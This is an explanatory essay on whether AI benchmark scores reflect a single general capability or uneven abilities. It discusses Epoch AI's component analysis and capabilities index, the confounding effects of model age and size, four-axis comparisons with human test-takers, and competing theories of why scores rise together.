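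Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied this method to benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance, which, with a few dozen benchmarks, corresponds to a typical correlation between benchmarks of just under 0.5. All the weights were positive, and the largest were similar, ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI calls this component "general capability" because a model can raise its score on it by doing better on any of the benchmarks.

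Principal component analysis (PCA) finds components even in random numbers, so Epoch AI compared its results with those from random data of the same shape. The first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. That remaining half of the variance may still include real abilities, because PCA can't easily distinguish a narrow ability from noise. If a model is unusually good at only one benchmark, that strength contributes little to any shared component.

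*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores. By this measure, models' abilities are about as closely correlated as people's.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score on a common scale, even if the models took different tests. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the calculation comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

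expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

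Epoch AI estimates all three quantities from the benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In November 2026 it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched.

The method introduced in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one number can describe a model's capabilities. The researchers acknowledged that this is "of course not the case", but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

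A single number leaves out some of the differences between the models of early 2025. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues put o3 at 2.51, o3-mini at 2.29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09. The best models were improving by about 0.55 a year, so o3-mini's lead over GPT-4.5 was equivalent to four or five months of progress. But o3-mini was 51 points ahead of GPT-4.5 on AIME 2024 and 12 points behind it on SimpleBench, so no single ranking of the two models can match both results.

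### The Claude-related component

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis has both positive and negative weights. These seven benchmarks account for about 80% of it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Simulated office work | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Using a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a desktop computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
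| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicting simple physics from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | −0.26 |

A model gets a high total if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general level would predict. The analyst showed these weights to a colleague, who said, "it's Claude". The five highest totals all belonged to Claude models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the five lowest to OpenAI models: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o mini and two versions of GPT-4o.

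This is better evidence of a difference between companies than most of the comparisons from early 2025. In ADeLe's profiles and the launch tables, whether a model was a reasoning model seemed to matter more than who made it, but here OpenAI's chat and reasoning models were on the same side. GPT-4o mini was certainly not good at extremely hard mathematics, so its low total presumably came from doing worse on agent tasks than its other scores would suggest.

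However, the component is only borderline significant. Its largest weight is on TheAgentCompany, whose early-2025 results compared Anthropic's newest model with the much older GPT-4o. Ho and colleagues used a different method and found a similar pattern in the scores that their single number predicted badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test with images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. But the two analyses aren't independent, because both use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

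Part of the pattern has lasted. Epoch AI now also calculates versions of its index from only the mathematics or only the software benchmarks. A model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but less good at other things (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have scored higher for software than overall, and lower for mathematics. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their overall scores.

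These versions of the index can't show whether models in general have improved faster at mathematics or at software, because Epoch AI scales both to rise at the same pace as the general index. They also measure difficulty by how well other models do, not by how well people do.

### The effect of age and size

A first component can be large even if the underlying abilities are largely unrelated. If psychologists tested children aged 3 to 18 together, the older ones would do better at reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, and one component would dominate because of age. Benchmark data have the same problem, since newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to have higher correlations.

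Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. On five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance on each benchmark. If it explained 60% on each and the benchmarks had nothing else in common, the first component would still account for about 68%. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell to 77%, so much of the agreement between benchmarks is not due to release date.

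Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as companies have specialized. Its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among those from the following six months. But each group had only seven models, and with so few, even randomly shuffled scores give a first component of 58% or more about one time in twenty. For the period that includes the first reasoning models, Krakauer had complete scores for just four models, too few to test.

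Krakauer also saw a sign that gains in one ability come at the expense of another, but it is probably an artifact of the method. After removing the general component, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in that component, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average, which leaves five scores that add up to about zero. Five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there is any trade-off.

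A model's size matters as well as its age. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied open models, whose parameter counts are public. The standard method produced one dominant factor that seemed mostly to reflect size. When Kearns accounted for size separately, that factor disappeared, and the new statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an earlier method based on size and PCA. Researchers can't easily repeat this for o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the models' sizes.

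*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures of ability using the answers of more than 4,000 open models to six benchmarks. The best description was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. Separate factors without a general one also reached 95%, but they fit the correlations between benchmarks less well. Many of the models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Still, the result suggests that the benchmarks measure something in common and that each also measures something of its own.

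### Missing scores and missing tests

Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible total. PCA needs a complete table, so Epoch AI left out models with fewer than eight scores and filled the remaining gaps with a weighted average of the five most similar models' scores.

Filling in missing scores this way can hide unevenness. If a model is unusually strong on a test that nobody has run on it, the filled-in score will make it look ordinary. The method could also exaggerate the Claude-related component, because the models most similar to a Claude model may be other Claude models. In that case, a few real results would count several times.

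More basically, a component can only reflect abilities that somebody has tested. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks the index used in September 2026, when it covered 264 models. SimpleBench has some questions about social situations, and TheAgentCompany involves simulated colleagues, but the list includes none of the early 2025 tests of emotions, false beliefs or cooperation. "General capability" therefore refers mostly to mathematics, science, coding and computer work.

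Some evidence suggests that a social test would rank models differently from other tests. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared rankings of 52 small models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Two tests of school and contest mathematics had a correlation of 0.86. SIQA, a test of common sense about social situations, had correlations of only 0.2 and 0.06 with two other common-sense tests, which cover everyday events and physical objects. Comparing only small models reduces the effect of size, but the result may not apply to frontier models. SIQA's low correlations may also be due to noise in the test.

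### One factor and uneven abilities at the same time

Suppose three models and a group of people take a puzzle test and a science test:

| | Puzzles | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 60 |
| Model B | 20 | 70 |
| Model C | 30 | 80 |
| Average person | 90 | 30 |

Each model's science score is exactly 50 points higher than its puzzle score, so the correlation between the tests across models is exactly 1, and the first component explains all the variance. Yet every model is far worse than people at puzzles and far better at science. Model C scores higher than model A on both tests, but it is still 60 points behind people on puzzles and 50 points ahead on science.

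PCA doesn't show this because it first subtracts the models' average on each test. That step removes whatever the models have in common, including a shared weakness at puzzles. Adding the average person as a fourth test-taker changes the correlation between puzzle and science scores from 1 to −0.82. The first component still explains 91% of the variance, but it now has opposite signs for puzzles and science, so it mostly separates the person from the models and no longer measures general ability.

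The ADeLe Team makes the same point about factor analysis, a similar method. If all the models in a sample have an ability, or all of them lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them and can't appear as a factor. For example, a study of frontier models in March 2025 would have had trouble finding a factor for ARC-AGI-2, because they all scored close to zero on it. The team adds that studies have found different numbers of factors: one in 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), another that year found one, and Epoch AI found two.

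Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged. The three models in the table, for example, have one factor and are jagged by human standards. The ADeLe Team overstates its case in calling it inconsistent to accept both claims. They would be inconsistent only if "jagged" meant that models' profiles differ from one another, which is a separate claim.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models and found a single general factor across 10 standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes that can't contain one. On the easy version with images, people scored about 96% from memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 41%, with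 large differences between its three runs, even though it could see a record of all its moves. On a harder test with abstract patterns, people got 81% right when the patterns were pictures but only 43% when they were strings of symbols. Models did better with symbols than with pictures, and GPT-5 got 54% of the symbol questions right.

The human samples were small, with 11 people on the box test and nine on the symbols, and the 81% comes from an earlier study. But the pattern still matches the example. The models' scores on standard benchmarks rise and fall together, yet the human results show nothing like the models' weakness with images.

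### A four-axis model that includes people

In September 2026 researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four and added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four positive weights, one for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named each ability after seeing which benchmarks depended on it most.

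| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
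| Legacy question answering | Older tests such as OpenBookQA and BoolQ | No fair comparison |

The low position on the last axis is misleading, because nobody has run these old tests on the newest models. The lead in science is better supported. On the chemistry questions, experts in the field scored 43% and the best model 81%, although the researchers point out that such questions reward broad recall more than research ability. None of the axes represents social skill.

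Four axes predicted held-out scores far better than one did. This is unsurprising, because a single number cannot rank ordinary people above a model on puzzles and below it on science. So the improvement supports the claim that models are uneven compared with people, but it is weaker evidence that models differ from one another in four ways.

The exact positions are much less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the method has to estimate four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the calculation gave different axes. The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the result depends on them as well as on the data.

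In six of the ten runs, the best models had passed average adults in fluid intelligence. In the other four, they hadn't, but they were about to pass every human group in agentic work. Both answers fit the scores equally well. The runs agreed that, compared with people, models were strongest in science and weaker in fluid intelligence. These positions date from the end of August. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so the weakness in fluid intelligence has probably shrunk.

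### Why the scores might go together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one separately. Scores still rise together in this world because customers want models that can do everything, so companies work on all the abilities at once.

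Past AI systems have shown both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict text from the internet, yet they outperformed specialized programs at many language tasks.

Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for more than a century. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others from the theory that one mental capacity causes it. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities and that these samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated, equally important skills and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36 skills and have a correlation of about 0.6, even though there is no general ability. In language models, the shared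 skills might include following instructions and keeping track of a long text. In another theory, called mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop, as when better reading makes it easier to learn science.

Epoch AI regards the Claude-related component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Companies also pay for training tasks specialized for particular industries, which would be less necessary if training on one kind of task improved all the others. But Epoch AI admits that neither point is conclusive. A company might buy specialized data even if general training worked well, to get slightly ahead in a valuable market.

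### Whether a program can check the answer

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy argues that models have a jagged frontier, with some abilities advancing faster than others, because they can practice only some tasks. He says a model can practice a task if it can start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have a program reward the good ones. A coding problem with automatic tests meets all three conditions. Planning a company's strategy meets none, since each attempt takes years and nobody can rerun it. Models have to improve at tasks like this through imitation or what Karpathy calls the "neural net magic of generalization".

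The theory fits much of the evidence since early 2025. In March 2025 most models failed at olympiad proofs, but by November 2026 Claude, with a mathematician's guidance, had proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that a computer could check. The best models in Epoch AI's office trial in autumn 2026 still fell short in judgment.

How easily answers can be checked explains the speed of progress better than it explains which abilities are strong at any one time. The answers to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are as easy to check as any, yet every model failed them in March 2025. Models had nearly solved them 20 months later. On emotional intelligence tests, leading models already did better than people in early 2025. Most of the models tested weren't reasoning models, so practice with automatic rewards doesn't explain their scores. They had presumably learned what people feel and do from the enormous amount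 of text on the subject.

The ability to check answers automatically can't explain the Claude-related component either, because programs can check both code and mathematics. Anthropic's statement about giving less weight to competition problems suggests that a company's choice of what to train also matters.

Some apparent unevenness also comes from comparing different products. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* (2026) reports Karpathy's observation that people who had tried only the free version of ChatGPT, or its voice mode, were talking past those who used the best paid models for programming. OpenAI's voice mode made silly mistakes, while its strongest coding model could restructure a whole code base in an hour. The two models differ in overall ability, so the contrast doesn't show that either one is uneven.

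### What would separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model was trained on, then checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. A high correlation would favor the deep explanation, and a low one would favor the contingent explanation. But outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which would make low correlations seem more common than they are.

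A developer could test this more cleanly by training several copies of one model, each on a different kind of task with the same amount of computing, and then testing every copy on all the tasks. If there is one underlying ability, the copy trained on mathematics should also get better at customer service, and vice versa. If there are many, each copy should improve mainly at its own task. Thomson's theory predicts a result in between, with each copy improving more on tasks that share more skills with its training.

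The small experiments so far give mixed evidence. The Llama model that Sclar and colleagues trained on false-belief stories improved a lot on a similar test but not on one with longer texts. In ADeLe's results, however, reasoning models also did better on the few questions about other people's minds.

Behavior in games would be an especially useful test, because a model can't take turns in the Battle of the Sexes just by recalling a fact. If training only on mathematics and code made a model start taking turns without being prompted to, the training would probably have improved a more general ability.
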